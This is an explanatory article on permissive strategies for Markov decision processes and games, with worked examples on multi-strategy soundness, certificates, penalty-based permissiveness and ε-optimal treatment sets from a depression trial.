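# Permissive strategies in Markov decision processes: sets of policies that all meet a specification

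## Policies, specifications, and why a single optimal policy says little about robustness

A permissive strategy is a set of policies for a Markov decision process (MDP) that all meet a stated requirement, such as reaching a bad state with probability at most 0.3. An MDP models decision-making under chance using states and actions, where each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Planning algorithms normally return one policy, the best by some measure. A permissive strategy leaves some choices open, and the requirement holds however the controller later makes them.

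Permissive strategies are studied in formal verification, a part of computer science where researchers prove guarantees about a system before it runs. Engineers have practical reasons to leave a controller's choices open. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) considers controllers whose actions may unexpectedly become unavailable at run time, or for which new constraints make some actions preferable to others. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) gives similar reasons for computer-controlled physical systems, where new information about the environment arrives or another layer of the control software has to choose the action. It describes permissive strategies as structures that capture "large sets of locally admissible actions", where classical methods would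 give one strategy.

A policy's probability of reaching the bad state is a poor guide to its robustness, meaning whether the requirement still holds if the controller departs slightly from the policy.

### Models, policies and specifications

An MDP consists of a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state; a finite set of actions; and a function that gives, for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over next states. Fixing a policy removes all the choices and leaves a Markov chain, a process that moves by chance alone. An event such as "the process eventually reaches the bad state" then has a definite probability.

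Papers in this area also call a policy a strategy, scheduler or controller. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given situation. A randomised policy picks actions according to probabilities, for instance each of two actions half the time. A memoryless policy chooses based only on the current state, whereas a history-dependent policy may use the whole path that led there.

A specification is a requirement with a threshold. The simplest kind bounds the probability of reaching a target, from above if the target is bad and from below if it is good. The other common kind bounds an expected total reward. Each action in each state carries a non-negative reward, the rewards add up along the path, and the specification limits the average total. A "reward" is often something to keep low, such as time or energy. One example from Dräger and colleagues is that a robot should need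 at most five moves on average to reach its destination. They also note that reachability is a special case of expected reward. If the process collects a reward of 1 when it reaches the target and nothing anywhere else, the expected total is the probability of reaching the target.

Neither kind of specification discounts the future. Reinforcement learning and operations research usually give later rewards less weight, but verification gives early and late events full weight because a crash in the thousandth step is as bad as a crash in the first.

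### A small example with a conflict in it

This example is adapted from *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015). The process starts in state s0, where the controller chooses action a or b. Action a leads to state s1 with probability 0.6, and b leads there with probability 0.4. In s1 the controller chooses between c, which leads to the bad state with probability 0.6, and d, which leads to it with probability 0.4. Every other outcome is a safe end, where nothing further happens. The specification is that the process reaches the bad state with probability at most 0.3.

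Two choices with two options each make four deterministic memoryless policies.

| Policy | Probability of the bad state | Within the limit of 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| a, c | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | no |
| a, d | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | yes |
| b, c | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | yes |
| b, d | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | yes |

The three safe policies together form a permissive strategy. The natural way to give this set to a controller is to list the allowed actions for each state, called a multi-strategy in the literature. A policy complies with a multi-strategy if it uses only allowed actions. A multi-strategy is sound if every compliant policy meets the specification.

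Together, the three safe policies use actions a and b in s0 and c and d in s1, which are all the available actions. A multi-strategy that allows all of them is unsound because it also allows the unsafe policy (a, c). A multi-strategy specifies the allowed actions in each state separately, so it contains every combination of them. The set {(a, d), (b, c), (b, d)} is missing (a, c), so no multi-strategy contains exactly these three policies.

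There are nine multi-strategies for this MDP, since each state has three non-empty sets of actions to choose from. Four of them allow both a and c and are unsound. Of the five sound ones, two are as large as possible:

- allow a and b in s0, and only d in s1;
- allow only b in s0, and both c and d in s1.

Both multi-strategies have a worst-case value of 0.24, meaning no compliant policy reaches the bad state with a higher probability. Adding the missing action to either one allows the combination a, c again. Neither contains the other, so there is no single best multi-strategy for this specification.

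Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, measure permissiveness as the number of allowed state-action pairs, and note that several multi-strategies may share the highest count. Here the two multi-strategies still tie, since each allows three of the four pairs, while any single deterministic policy allows two. A user who cares more about some actions than others can weight them, which may break the tie, but the specification itself gives no reason to prefer keeping a over keeping c.

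Memory would remove the conflict. Suppose the controller may use c or d in s1 after choosing b in s0, but only d after choosing a. This rule covers all three safe policies, and its worst case is still 0.24. Junges and colleagues mention finite memory as a possible solution in principle, but it requires splitting s1 into two states, one for each way of arriving, and in a larger model such copies multiply. An ordinary multi-strategy cannot express the rule, and Baier and colleagues list the restriction to memoryless strategies among its limitations.

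Another option is to list the forbidden combinations, here only a together with c, and permit everything else. Junges and colleagues call such combinations conflict sets and show that the list can grow exponentially with the number of states. They construct a chain of decisions in which one action moves the process towards the bad state for certain and the other does so with probability one half. They set the limit so that using the certain action at any half of the decisions just exceeds it. With twenty decisions, every choice of ten is a separate minimal conflict set, so there are 184,756 of them. This is much of the reason so much of the literature uses the cruder format of allowed actions per state.

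### Why an optimal policy can have no margin

The safest policy in the example chooses b and d, and reaches the bad state with probability 0.16, below the limit of 0.3. Replacing either b by a or d by c raises the probability to 0.24, which is still within the limit. Making both replacements raises it to 0.36, which is over the limit. We cannot tell from the figure of 0.16 alone which of these changes are acceptable.

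Usually the controller also has rewards to earn, which makes the problem worse. Suppose actions a and c each earn a reward of 1, and b and d earn nothing. The policy a, c would earn 1.6 on average, but it exceeds the limit. The best deterministic policy that stays within the limit is a, d, which earns 1 and leaves 0.06 of the permitted probability unused.

A randomised policy can use up that remainder. Suppose the policy plays a with probability p, and let x be the overall probability that it plays c. The process visits s1 at most once, so the expected reward is p + x. The probability of the bad state is 0.16 + 0.08p + 0.2x. Each unit of reward therefore adds 0.08 to the risk if it comes from a, and 0.2 if it comes from c. So the policy should always play a, which brings the risk to 0.24, and use the remaining 0.06 on c, which gives x = 0.06/0.2 = 0.3. Since the process reaches s1 with probability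 0.6, the policy plays c on half of the visits.

The resulting policy earns 1.3, more than any other policy within the limit, and reaches the bad state with probability exactly 0.3. If the controller plays c 51% of the time instead of 50%, the probability becomes 0.6 × (0.51 × 0.6 + 0.49 × 0.4) = 0.3012, which violates the specification. A rounding error or a slightly biased random number generator could easily cause a change of one percentage point.

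The effect does not depend on the example's convenient numbers. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider MDPs with a reward to maximise and a limit on expected cost. They prove that if every policy that maximises reward while ignoring the limit exceeds it, then every policy that is optimal within the limit has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit.

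Each policy can be described by how often, on average, it uses each action in each state. Reward and cost are both linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies describes another achievable policy. Suppose a policy is optimal within the cost limit but costs strictly less than the limit. Averaging its frequencies with those of an unrestricted optimum, with a small weight w on the latter, gives a new policy. Its reward rises in proportion to w, because the unrestricted optimum earns strictly more. Its cost also rises in proportion to w, so it stays within the limit when w is small enough. The new policy therefore meets the limit and earns more than the supposed optimum, which is a contradiction.

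In the example, blending a, d with a, c gives a reward of 1 + 0.6w and a risk of 0.24 + 0.12w. The risk reaches 0.3 at w = 0.5, where the policy chooses c half the time. Fan and colleagues state their theorem for discounted rewards and costs, but the argument uses only the linearity and the averaging, which also hold here.

The theorem's condition would fail if the limit were 0.4, because the unrestricted optimum a, c would satisfy it with 0.04 to spare and the limit would not affect the solution. The result also changes if only deterministic policies are allowed. There are finitely many of them, so the best one will often stay below the limit, as a, d does. But that margin is a coincidence of the numbers, and the same policy would have none if the limit were 0.24.

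Optimisation uses up the whole safety margin when the safety limit lowers the achievable reward and the policy may randomise, though optimal policies are not always fragile. Fan and colleagues treat using the whole margin as a goal. Their learning algorithm includes a term that pushes the cost up towards the limit whenever the policy is strictly inside it. On a standard simulated navigation task, the algorithm earned more reward and tracked the limit more closely than the methods they compared it with. This helps someone who wants the most reward within a fixed safety limit, but it leaves less room for small deviations.

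Such policies can also be found efficiently. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an algorithm that decides whether a strategy can satisfy several probabilistic requirements at once and, if so, produces one. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the MDP.

No sound multi-strategy contains the policy that earns 1.3. A multi-strategy containing it would have to allow a, c and d, and then the policy a, c, which violates the specification, would also comply. The best reward within a sound multi-strategy is 1, so in this example leaving the choice among allowed actions free lowers the best reward by 0.3.

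### Certifying a given set of actions

A multi-strategy is sound only if every policy that complies with it is safe. Thirty states with two allowed actions each already give more than a billion deterministic compliant policies and infinitely many randomised ones.

A multi-strategy can be checked without going through its compliant policies one by one. Deleting the blocked actions from the MDP leaves a smaller MDP whose policies are exactly those that comply with the multi-strategy. The multi-strategy is sound if and only if the worst value that any policy can produce in this smaller MDP meets the threshold. The worst value is the highest probability of reaching a bad state if the specification sets an upper limit on that probability, and the lowest probability of reaching a goal if it sets a lower limit. Dräger and colleagues use the same reduction for a more general model, in which an opponent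 makes some of the choices.

Working backwards from the end gives the worst case for each multi-strategy. If the multi-strategy allows a, b and d, only d is available in s1, so the value of s1 is 0.4. In s0 the controller can choose between 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the worst case is the larger, 0.24. If the multi-strategy allows b, c and d, the value of s1 is the larger of 0.6 and 0.4, and the value of s0 is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Allowing all four actions gives 0.36, and the check fails.

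The guarantee also covers randomised policies. A policy that mixes allowed actions gets a weighted average of their values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Memory does not let a policy do worse either. The allowed actions in s1 and their transition probabilities are the same whatever happened earlier, so the bound for s1 holds after every history. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) recalls the general result that some memoryless deterministic policy always attains the extreme value for reachability probabilities and expected total rewards. Checking the worst case over these policies is therefore enough to cover all policies. Definitions of compliance often cover only memoryless policies, but the guarantee also holds for policies with memory.

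In larger models with loops there is no last step to start from, and the values of all states depend on one another. The calculation then becomes a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, with one variable for each state and one constraint for each allowed action in each state. The thirty-state case above needs thirty variables and sixty constraints. Some algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, but practical tools mostly use iterative methods. Value iteration repeatedly improves an estimate for every state, and policy iteration improves a policy step by step. Both can take exponential time in the worst case, although experiments by Hartmanns and colleagues found modern variants of value iteration to be a sensible default.

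Checking a given multi-strategy is thus a routine task. Finding the most permissive sound one is NP-hard, as Dräger and colleagues proved.

Even when the computation is routine, the software can still be wrong. Hartmanns and colleagues constructed a simple family of MDPs on which every linear-programming solver they tried with ordinary floating-point arithmetic returned wrong results. When the claim is a safety guarantee, it helps to have evidence that a much simpler program can check. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) provides such evidence as one number per state.

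One way to bound the probability of reaching a bad state from above is to assign 1 to the bad state and a number between 0 and 1 to every other state. Each allowed action then has an average, taken over the numbers at the next states and weighted by their probabilities. If no action's average is above the number at the state where it is taken, each number is an upper bound on the probability of reaching the bad state from that state, whichever allowed actions the policy chooses.

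For the multi-strategy that allows a, b and d, we can assign 0.3 to s0, 0.5 to s1 and 0 to the safe ends. In s0, action a gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and action b gives 0.2, neither of which exceeds 0.3. In s1, action d gives 0.4, which does not exceed 0.5. These checks prove the limit of 0.3. The assigned numbers need not equal the exact values, which are 0.24 for s0 and 0.4 for s1. If c were also allowed, it would give 0.6 in s1, which exceeds 0.5, so the certificate would fail there.

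Lower bounds need more care. Suppose a specification requires reaching a goal with probability at least 0.9, and one allowed action in some state is to wait there. A naive check that only requires the average bound not to drop after each allowed action would accept a lower bound of 1 for that state, because waiting leaves the bound at 1. Yet a policy that always waits never reaches the goal. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore give each state a second number, a kind of distance to the goal. Wherever the claimed bound is positive, every allowed action must have at least one possible outcome that reduces this distance, which rules out the waiting action.

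The team proved the soundness of these certificates in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, and generated a formally verified checker from the proofs. They also extended Storm, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, to produce certificates. The checks helped them find bugs in their implementation.

### Which deviations the certificate covers

Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, name robustness as an interesting application of permissive strategies, because these make it possible to assess whether a slight change to a strategy preserves the specification. "Slight change" can mean several things, and a sound multi-strategy, such as the earlier one that allows a, b and d, does not cover all of them.

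- A switch to another allowed action, such as from a to b, is safe, because soundness covers every compliant policy.
- A shift in action probabilities is safe as long as all the probability stays on allowed actions, but a policy that needs both c and d after a, like the one that earns 1.3, has no such protection and calls for a margin of the kind that work on regions of randomised controllers supplied in 2017 and 2018.
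- A slip to a blocked action lies outside the guarantee: a controller that plays a and then always slips from d to c reaches the bad state with probability 0.36, and only a separate bound on how often it slips can rule that out.

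## 1987 to 2011: the least restrictive controller in games without chance

The search for controllers that forbid as little as possible began with models without probabilities. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham modelled a process, such as a production line, as a generator of event sequences. A supervisor watches the events and disables some of those that could come next. It cannot disable uncontrollable events, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet, and it never chooses the next event itself. It is therefore a kind of multi-strategy, except that the set of events it allows may depend on the whole history and not only on the current state.

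The supervisor has to keep the process within a given set of legal sequences. This may be impossible, because an uncontrollable event can lead out of the set. A set is controllable if, whenever the process has produced the beginning of a sequence in the set, every uncontrollable event that can come next extends it to the beginning of some sequence in the set.

Merging two controllable sets gives another controllable set, because any beginning of a sequence in the merged set comes from one of the two originals, and an uncontrollable event cannot take it out of that original. If both sets contain only legal sequences, so does the merged set. Merging all the controllable sets of legal sequences therefore gives the unique largest such set. The supervisor that enforces this set is the least restrictive, since every other correct supervisor allows only part of what it allows.

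Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, showed how to compute this largest set. The algorithm starts from the legal sequences and removes those from which an uncontrollable event leads outside the set. Each removal may make other sequences fail the same test, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. If the process has m states and the requirement has n, this takes at most mn rounds, according to a survey by Ramadge and Wonham, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). The total time is polynomial in m and n, but m grows exponentially with the number of components that run side by side.

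The survey's example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is one-way and serves only one of the animals, and the supervisor can close all of the doors except one. The animals must never be in the same room, and it must always remain possible for both to return to their starting rooms. The least restrictive supervisor lets either animal leave while both are in their starting rooms. If the cat leaves first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse use only the rooms from which it can get back.

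When requirements only forbid things, an engineer can also compute a least restrictive supervisor for each requirement and enable only the events that all of these supervisors enable. The combined supervisor is the least restrictive one for all the requirements together. If tasks must also remain possible to finish, as in the maze, two supervisors can block each other, so the engineer has to check for this separately.

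### Why safety has a largest solution and eventual goals do not

Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, in *Permissive strategies* (2002), treat control as a game on a finite graph. The controller chooses the move at some positions, and the environment chooses at the others. The controller must win whatever the environment does. In a safety game, the controller wins if the play never enters a bad position.

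An algorithm for solving a safety game starts with all the positions that are not bad. It removes a controller's position if every move from it leads outside the remaining set, and an environment's position if any move does. It repeats this until no more positions can be removed. The largest winning multi-strategy needs no memory and allows every move that stays inside the final set. No winning policy can use any other move, because the environment can force a bad position from anywhere outside the set.

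In the MDP with the limit of 0.3, actions a and c conflicted because each used up part of the permitted risk. In a safety game without chance, each move either stays in the safe set or leaves it, so allowing one move never makes another unsafe.

Goals that the controller must eventually reach are different. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) gives a game with two states. In s0 the controller can stay or move to s1, and the specification is that it eventually reaches s1. The controller can stay any finite number of times before leaving, so the rule "stay at most n times" is sound for every number n.

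A largest sound set would have to include all of these rules. But then, however often the controller has already stayed, the set allows it to stay once more. So it also allows staying for ever, which violates the specification. Any sound rule can be replaced by a more generous one, and the sequence has no last member. (From 2023, researchers returned to such loops with rules about repeated choices in place of fixed action sets.)

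Safety requirements differ because a play that breaks one does so at a definite step, and a multi-strategy can block the move that leads there. Staying in s0 forever breaks the specification even though no single step is wrong. The maze requirement avoids this difficulty because the animals only have to be able to return, and any sequence of moves that can be completed within one set can still be completed after that set is merged with another.

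Bernet and colleagues prove that the loop is typical, in that a game has a largest winning multi-strategy only if it is essentially a safety game. Suppose some infinite path stays within the positions from which the controller can win, but loses. For every finite beginning of this path, some winning policy follows the path that far and then switches to safer play. A multi-strategy that includes all these policies allows every finite beginning of the path, and hence the whole losing path.

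### Including every memoryless policy

A largest set seldom exists, so Bernet and colleagues use a weaker requirement. They call a winning multi-strategy permissive if it allows every behaviour of every memoryless winning policy. This definition is narrower than the general sense of "permissive strategy".

They work with parity games, in which every position has a whole number called its priority. The controller wins an infinite play if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Parity games can express any requirement that a finite automaton can recognise, including eventually reaching a goal.

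One of their examples has three positions, all belonging to the controller. Positions u and v have priority 2, and w has priority 1, so the controller loses if it visits w infinitely often. It can move from u to v or w, from w only to v, and from v to u or back to v. A memoryless multi-strategy can break the losing cycle u, w, v, u by blocking either the move from u to w or the move from v to u. These are two maximal solutions, like the two maximal multi-strategies in the MDP example, and again memory can combine them. The controller could allow the move from v to u only until it has visited w once, or only until it has visited w five times. There are therefore many permissive multi-strategies, and none of them is the largest.

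Existence is easy to see. As Wen and colleagues note, a finite game has only finitely many memoryless winning policies, and a controller can use memory to combine them. Bernet and colleagues have a more economical method, which turns the parity game into a safety game with counters:

- The controller keeps a counter for each odd priority. It adds one whenever the play visits a position with that priority, and resets the counter to zero whenever the play visits a smaller priority.
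- The limit of each counter is the number of positions that have its priority. When a full counter has to increase, it carries over to the counter for the next smaller odd priority, as in ordinary addition. If there is no smaller one, the counters overflow, and the controller treats this as a bad position.

A play in which no counter overflows is winning, because in a losing play the smallest priority that recurs for ever is odd, and its counter eventually overflows. The limits are also high enough for every memoryless winning policy. Under such a policy, a play that returns to a position of odd priority must pass a smaller priority on the way, since otherwise it could repeat the loop for ever and lose. The counters therefore never overflow, and the largest solution of the safety game includes all the policy's behaviour.

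In the example, only w has an odd priority, so its counter stops at 1. The resulting multi-strategy allows one visit to w and blocks the move from u to w afterwards. This limit comes from the size of the graph. A higher limit would also be sound and allow more visits.

The safety game can be exponentially larger than the parity game, but its solution has a compact description. If the controller can win from a position with one counter reading, it can also win from there with any lower reading, so the maximum winning reading for each position describes the whole multi-strategy. With n positions and d priorities, the computation takes time of order n^(d/2+1). This matched the best bound then known for deciding who wins, and the procedure is the same as Jurdziński's existing algorithm for that simpler problem.

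In some games, a multi-strategy can be permissive under this definition and still leave the controller no freedom. In the loop with s0 and s1, the only memoryless policy that wins is to leave at once, so a multi-strategy that allows only this is permissive.

### Charging for blocked moves

Bouyer, Duflot and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Permissivity in Finite Games*, measured permissiveness with a number instead of by comparing sets. Each move has a weight, and a multi-strategy incurs that weight as a penalty every time the play passes through a state where it blocks the move. The penalty of a multi-strategy is the highest total over all the plays it allows. The aim is to find the lowest penalty among the multi-strategies that guarantee the controller reaches its goal. Later work on games with chance also considers static penalties, which do not depend on how often the play passes through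 a state where a move is blocked.

Here is their example with the states renamed. From the start the controller can move to x, y or z.

- Blocking the move to x costs 5, and blocking the move to y costs 1.
- State x leads to the goal or to a losing state, and blocking the losing move costs 6.
- State y leads back to the start.
- State z leads to the goal or to x, and blocking the move to x costs 2.

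In x the controller must incur a penalty of 6. In z it can block the move to x for a penalty of 2, or allow it and risk the penalty of 6 in x, so it blocks the move.

| Allowed at the start | Penalty at the start | Highest penalty afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| only z | 5 + 1 = 6 | 2 | 8 |
| x and z | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| x, y and z on the first visit, then x and z | 0, then 1 | 6 | 7 |

The lowest possible penalty is 7. Going only through z does not achieve it, even though the penalty from z onward is the lowest, because blocking the other two moves adds more to the penalty than it saves. Penalties make any two multi-strategies comparable, but a weakness of the measure is that allowing more does not always lower the penalty. The multi-strategy in the last row allows everything that the one above it allows, and a trip through y as well, yet both have a penalty of 7. The controller could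 allow that trip any finite number of times without changing the penalty.

For reaching a goal with penalties that add up, Bouyer and colleagues proved that a best multi-strategy always exists, needs no memory, and can be found in polynomial time. At each state, their algorithm sorts the moves by the penalty still to come after each one, lowest first. If a set allows some move, adding a move with a lower future penalty cannot raise the maximum, and it avoids the penalty for blocking that move. Some best set therefore consists of all the moves up to some point in the list, so a state with twenty moves has only twenty candidate sets to check instead of over a million. The algorithm computes the best penalty for winning within one step, then two, and so on up to the number of states. The resulting multi-strategy may use memory, which a second procedure removes without raising the penalty.

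Goeminne and Monmege's *Permissive Equilibria in Multiplayer Reachability Games* later used the same penalties in games with several players, and required every combination of compliant policies to be an equilibrium.

### Discounted and average penalties

An early restriction may matter more than a late one, so the 2009 work also considers discounted penalties, where a penalty incurred after n steps is multiplied by λ^n for some λ between 0 and 1. It considers average penalties per step as well. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) extends the average penalty to parity games, where the play never ends. The results depend on whether penalties are summed, discounted or averaged.

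| Setting | Does a best multi-strategy always exist? | Memory | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, total penalty | yes | none needed | polynomial time |
| Reach a goal, discounted or average penalty | no | two memoryless phases come as close as desired | NP ∩ coNP |
| Parity game, long-run average penalty | yes | sometimes infinite | NP ∩ coNP |

The complexity in the last two rows is that of deciding whether the controller can keep the penalty within a given bound. For a problem in NP ∩ coNP, every correct answer, yes or no, has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Such a problem cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals coNP, which most researchers doubt.

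The loop shows why discounting can leave no best solution. Suppose the controller can stay in a state or move to the goal, and blocking either move carries a penalty of 1. If it never blocks anything, its penalty is zero but it may never reach the goal. If it allows both moves for n steps and then blocks staying, the penalty is λ^n. With λ = 0.9, that is about 0.005 after fifty steps, and it keeps falling as n grows but never reaches zero. The general solution has the same form: the controller follows one memoryless multi-strategy that keeps penalties low for a long time, then a second that forces the play to the goal.

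In a parity game, the controller can keep postponing the penalty for blocking a move. The 2011 example has a loop that the controller must leave infinitely often, and each time it blocks the loop it incurs a penalty of 2. Blocking the loop once every k moves gives an average penalty of about 2/k per move. If k grows without limit during the play, the long-run average is zero, and the controller still leaves the loop infinitely often. A controller with finite memory cannot keep lengthening the gaps, so its average stays above zero. In both examples, a better score only means longer delays, which is of little use to an engineer who wants alternatives when an action fails.

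Bouyer and colleagues find the optimum in parity games by translating the problem into a game with ordinary policies, where one move stands for a set of allowed moves. A direct translation has exponentially many moves. They avoid this by letting the controller allow or block one move at a time, while the environment keeps track of its choice among the allowed moves. They also give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time if the number of priorities is bounded and every blocked move carries a penalty of 1.

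Dräger and colleagues observe that the papers of 2002, 2009 and 2011 do not consider games with chance or randomised policies, and that their results are purely theoretical. The papers do not measure how long a multi-strategy takes to compute or how much freedom it leaves in a realistic model.

A game without chance can represent an unreliable action only by letting the environment choose the outcome, so a small risk counts as much as a certain failure. In the MDP with the limit of 0.3, the environment could always steer the process into the bad state, so the controller would have no winning policy. Adding probabilities restores the three safe policies, but also the shared budget of risk. Dräger and colleagues found that a best memoryless multi-strategy may then no longer exist, even for reaching a goal.

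## 2008 to 2011: near-optimal action sets for human decision makers

Researchers working on medical decision support had a different reason to use sets of allowed actions. In *MDPs with Non-Deterministic Policies*, Milani Fard and Pineau (2008) wanted to use MDPs to plan courses of treatment, and expected doctors to resist software that names a single treatment without leaving room for their judgement. Their journal version, *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2011), also mentions pilots. In such settings a person makes the final choice, and the best few actions often differ little in value. The person may also know things the model leaves out, such as which side effects a patient will accept or what a drug costs.

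Milani Fard and Pineau therefore give the person a set of allowed actions in each state. They call this a non-deterministic policy, a term from the theory of computation. It is the same as a multi-strategy. A stochastic (randomised) policy, by contrast, fixes the probability of each action. If it prescribes drug A 70% of the time and drug B otherwise, its expected result is a weighted average of the results for each drug. A non-deterministic policy that allows both drugs doesn't specify how often each is chosen, so this average can't be calculated. Milani Fard and Pineau instead assume that the person picks the worst allowed action in every state.

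### The worst-case value of an action set

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. Let R(s, a) be the average reward for action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) the probability that this action leads to state s′. The worst-case value of taking a in s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × min Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and the minimum over the actions a′ allowed in s′. The usual equation for an optimal policy, the Bellman optimality equation, has a maximum over all actions in place of this minimum. The worst-case value of a state is the lowest Q(s, a) among its allowed actions.

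Milani Fard and Pineau compute these values on the MDP without its blocked actions, as in the soundness check described earlier. They negate every reward, so that any standard algorithm for finding the best policy finds the worst one, and then negate the resulting values.

The specification requires an action set to be ε-optimal, meaning that its worst-case value in every state is at least 1 − ε times V*(s), the highest value any policy can achieve from there. With ε = 0.05, the person can lose at most 5% of the achievable value, whichever allowed actions they choose. The limit of 0.3 in the earlier MDP example applied only to the initial state, but this condition applies in every state, so it also protects a patient whose health has already declined. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) defend the use of a percentage on similar grounds, because a fixed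 margin that is harmless for a healthy patient could be a large part of the value still achievable for a very sick one.

### How choices in different states share the margin

An example from the 2008 paper reduces to three decisions in a row, with almost no discounting. In the first and second states, action a earns 0 and action b costs 3. In the third, a earns 100 and b earns 99. The best total is 100 from each of the three states, so a 5% margin requires a worst-case total of at least 95. Action a is always allowed.

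| States where b is also allowed | Worst-case total from the start | Within the 5% margin? |
|---|---|---|
| third | 99 | yes |
| second and third | 96 | yes |
| first and third | 96 | yes |
| first and second | 94 | no |
| all three | 93 | no |

Tang and colleagues explain why it is not enough to compute the optimal values once and allow every action whose own value is within 5% of the best. An action's optimal value assumes that all later choices will be optimal too, but the person may choose other allowed actions. In the example, each b on its own lowers the value by 3 or less, so this method allows all three, and the worst case falls to 93.

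Milani Fard and Pineau give a stricter test that does work one state at a time. It assumes that later choices will use up the whole margin, and allows an action only if

R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × (1 − ε)V*(s′) ≥ (1 − ε)V*(s).

The actions that pass form the conservative policy, which is unique and always ε-optimal. Rearranged, the condition allows an action to fall short of the best one by at most ε/(1 − ε) times its own immediate reward, or one nineteenth of that reward when ε is 0.05. In the example, b passes in the third state, where it falls short by 1 and earns 99 immediately, and fails in the other two. An action with no immediate reward passes only if it is exactly optimal. The conservative policy therefore leaves a doctor almost no choice in a medical model whose only reward is survival at the end.

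An ε-optimal set is non-augmentable if adding any action would break the condition. The second and third rows of the table are both non-augmentable at 5%, but their union is unsound, the same kind of conflict as between a and c in the MDP with the limit of 0.3. A non-augmentable set is only locally as large as possible, so a different set may allow more actions in total.

Milani Fard and Pineau also state that every non-augmentable set contains the conservative policy, but their example contradicts this if the margin is 6.5%. Allowing b in the first two states then gives a worst case of 94, above the limit of 93.5. Adding b in the third state would lower the worst case to 93, so the set is non-augmentable. The conservative policy includes b in the third state, so the set does not contain that policy.

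### Two ways to search for the largest set

Both algorithms search for the ε-optimal set with the most state-action pairs. An extra action in a state that patients rarely reach therefore counts as much as one in a common state.

The first algorithm is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It has a variable for each state-action pair, equal to 1 if the pair is allowed and 0 if not, and a number V(s) for each state. It has three kinds of constraint:

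- Every state keeps at least one action.
- V(s) is at least (1 − ε)V*(s).
- For each allowed pair, V(s) is at most the immediate reward plus the discounted average of V over the next states. For a blocked pair, a large constant added to the right-hand side makes this constraint irrelevant.

The second kind ensures that V(s) is high enough, and the third that V(s) never exceeds the true worst-case value. The objective gives each allowed pair so much weight that allowing one more always outweighs any loss of value within the margin. A general solver may have to consider all 2^n combinations of n pairs.

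The second algorithm starts from the conservative policy and adds one action at a time, recomputing the worst-case value after each addition. Adding an action can never raise this value, because the previous worst choice is still available. Once a set fails the condition, every set that contains it fails too, so the algorithm skips those sets. If the largest set has d more actions than the conservative policy, the search takes time of order n^d, multiplied by the time to solve one MDP.

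If the process can never return to a state, the search can be narrower, because the actions allowed in one state don't affect the values of later states. The algorithm then only needs to add the best action still blocked in each state. Bouyer and colleagues used a similar ordering to get a polynomial algorithm for games without chance. Here, however, the states still share one margin, and the search remains exponential in d.

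The pruned search can miss the largest set because it starts from the conservative policy, a drawback that the 2011 paper does not mention. Suppose the last choice in a chain is between values of 100 and 95.5, and four earlier states each offer an alternative that lowers the value by 1. With a 5% margin, the conservative policy includes the 95.5 option, which leaves no room for any of the other four. The largest set excludes that option and includes all four alternatives, and the MILP would find it.

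Milani Fard and Pineau suspected that finding the largest set is NP-complete but had no proof. They compared the MILP and the pruned search on random MDPs with five states, deterministic transitions and a discount factor of 0.95. Both took exponential time, but the pruned search slowed less as the number of state-action pairs grew and could handle a few hundred. Its running time rose with ε, because a looser margin leaves more sets to examine, while the MILP's stayed roughly constant. In one random MDP with four actions per state, the largest set grew from five pairs at ε = 0 to eight at ε = 0.03.

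### Treatment choices for depression

The clinical test used data from a depression trial in which more than 4,000 patients received up to four successive treatments. Milani Fard and Pineau described each patient by the treatment step and by a symptom score divided into four bands. With 19 treatments, this gave 304 state-action pairs, too many for the MILP. They set the reward to 1 if the patient reached remission and 0 otherwise, and estimated all probabilities from frequencies in the data.

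| Margin ε | Treatments allowed at the second step, over the four bands | Search time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.015 | 8 | 12.3 |
| 0.02 | 11 | 118.7 |

With ε = 0.02, a patient in the mildest band could receive cognitive therapy, either of two antidepressants, or a combination of two drugs. Milani Fard and Pineau suggest that a doctor could keep the whole table at hand and use a larger ε when relying more on their own assessment.

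The margins are small compared with the likely error in the data. If 100 patients in some state received a treatment and 30 recovered, the standard error of the recovery rate is about 4.6 percentage points, while a 2% margin on that rate is 0.6 points. Chance therefore strongly affects which treatments fall inside the set, and the guarantee holds only for the estimated model.

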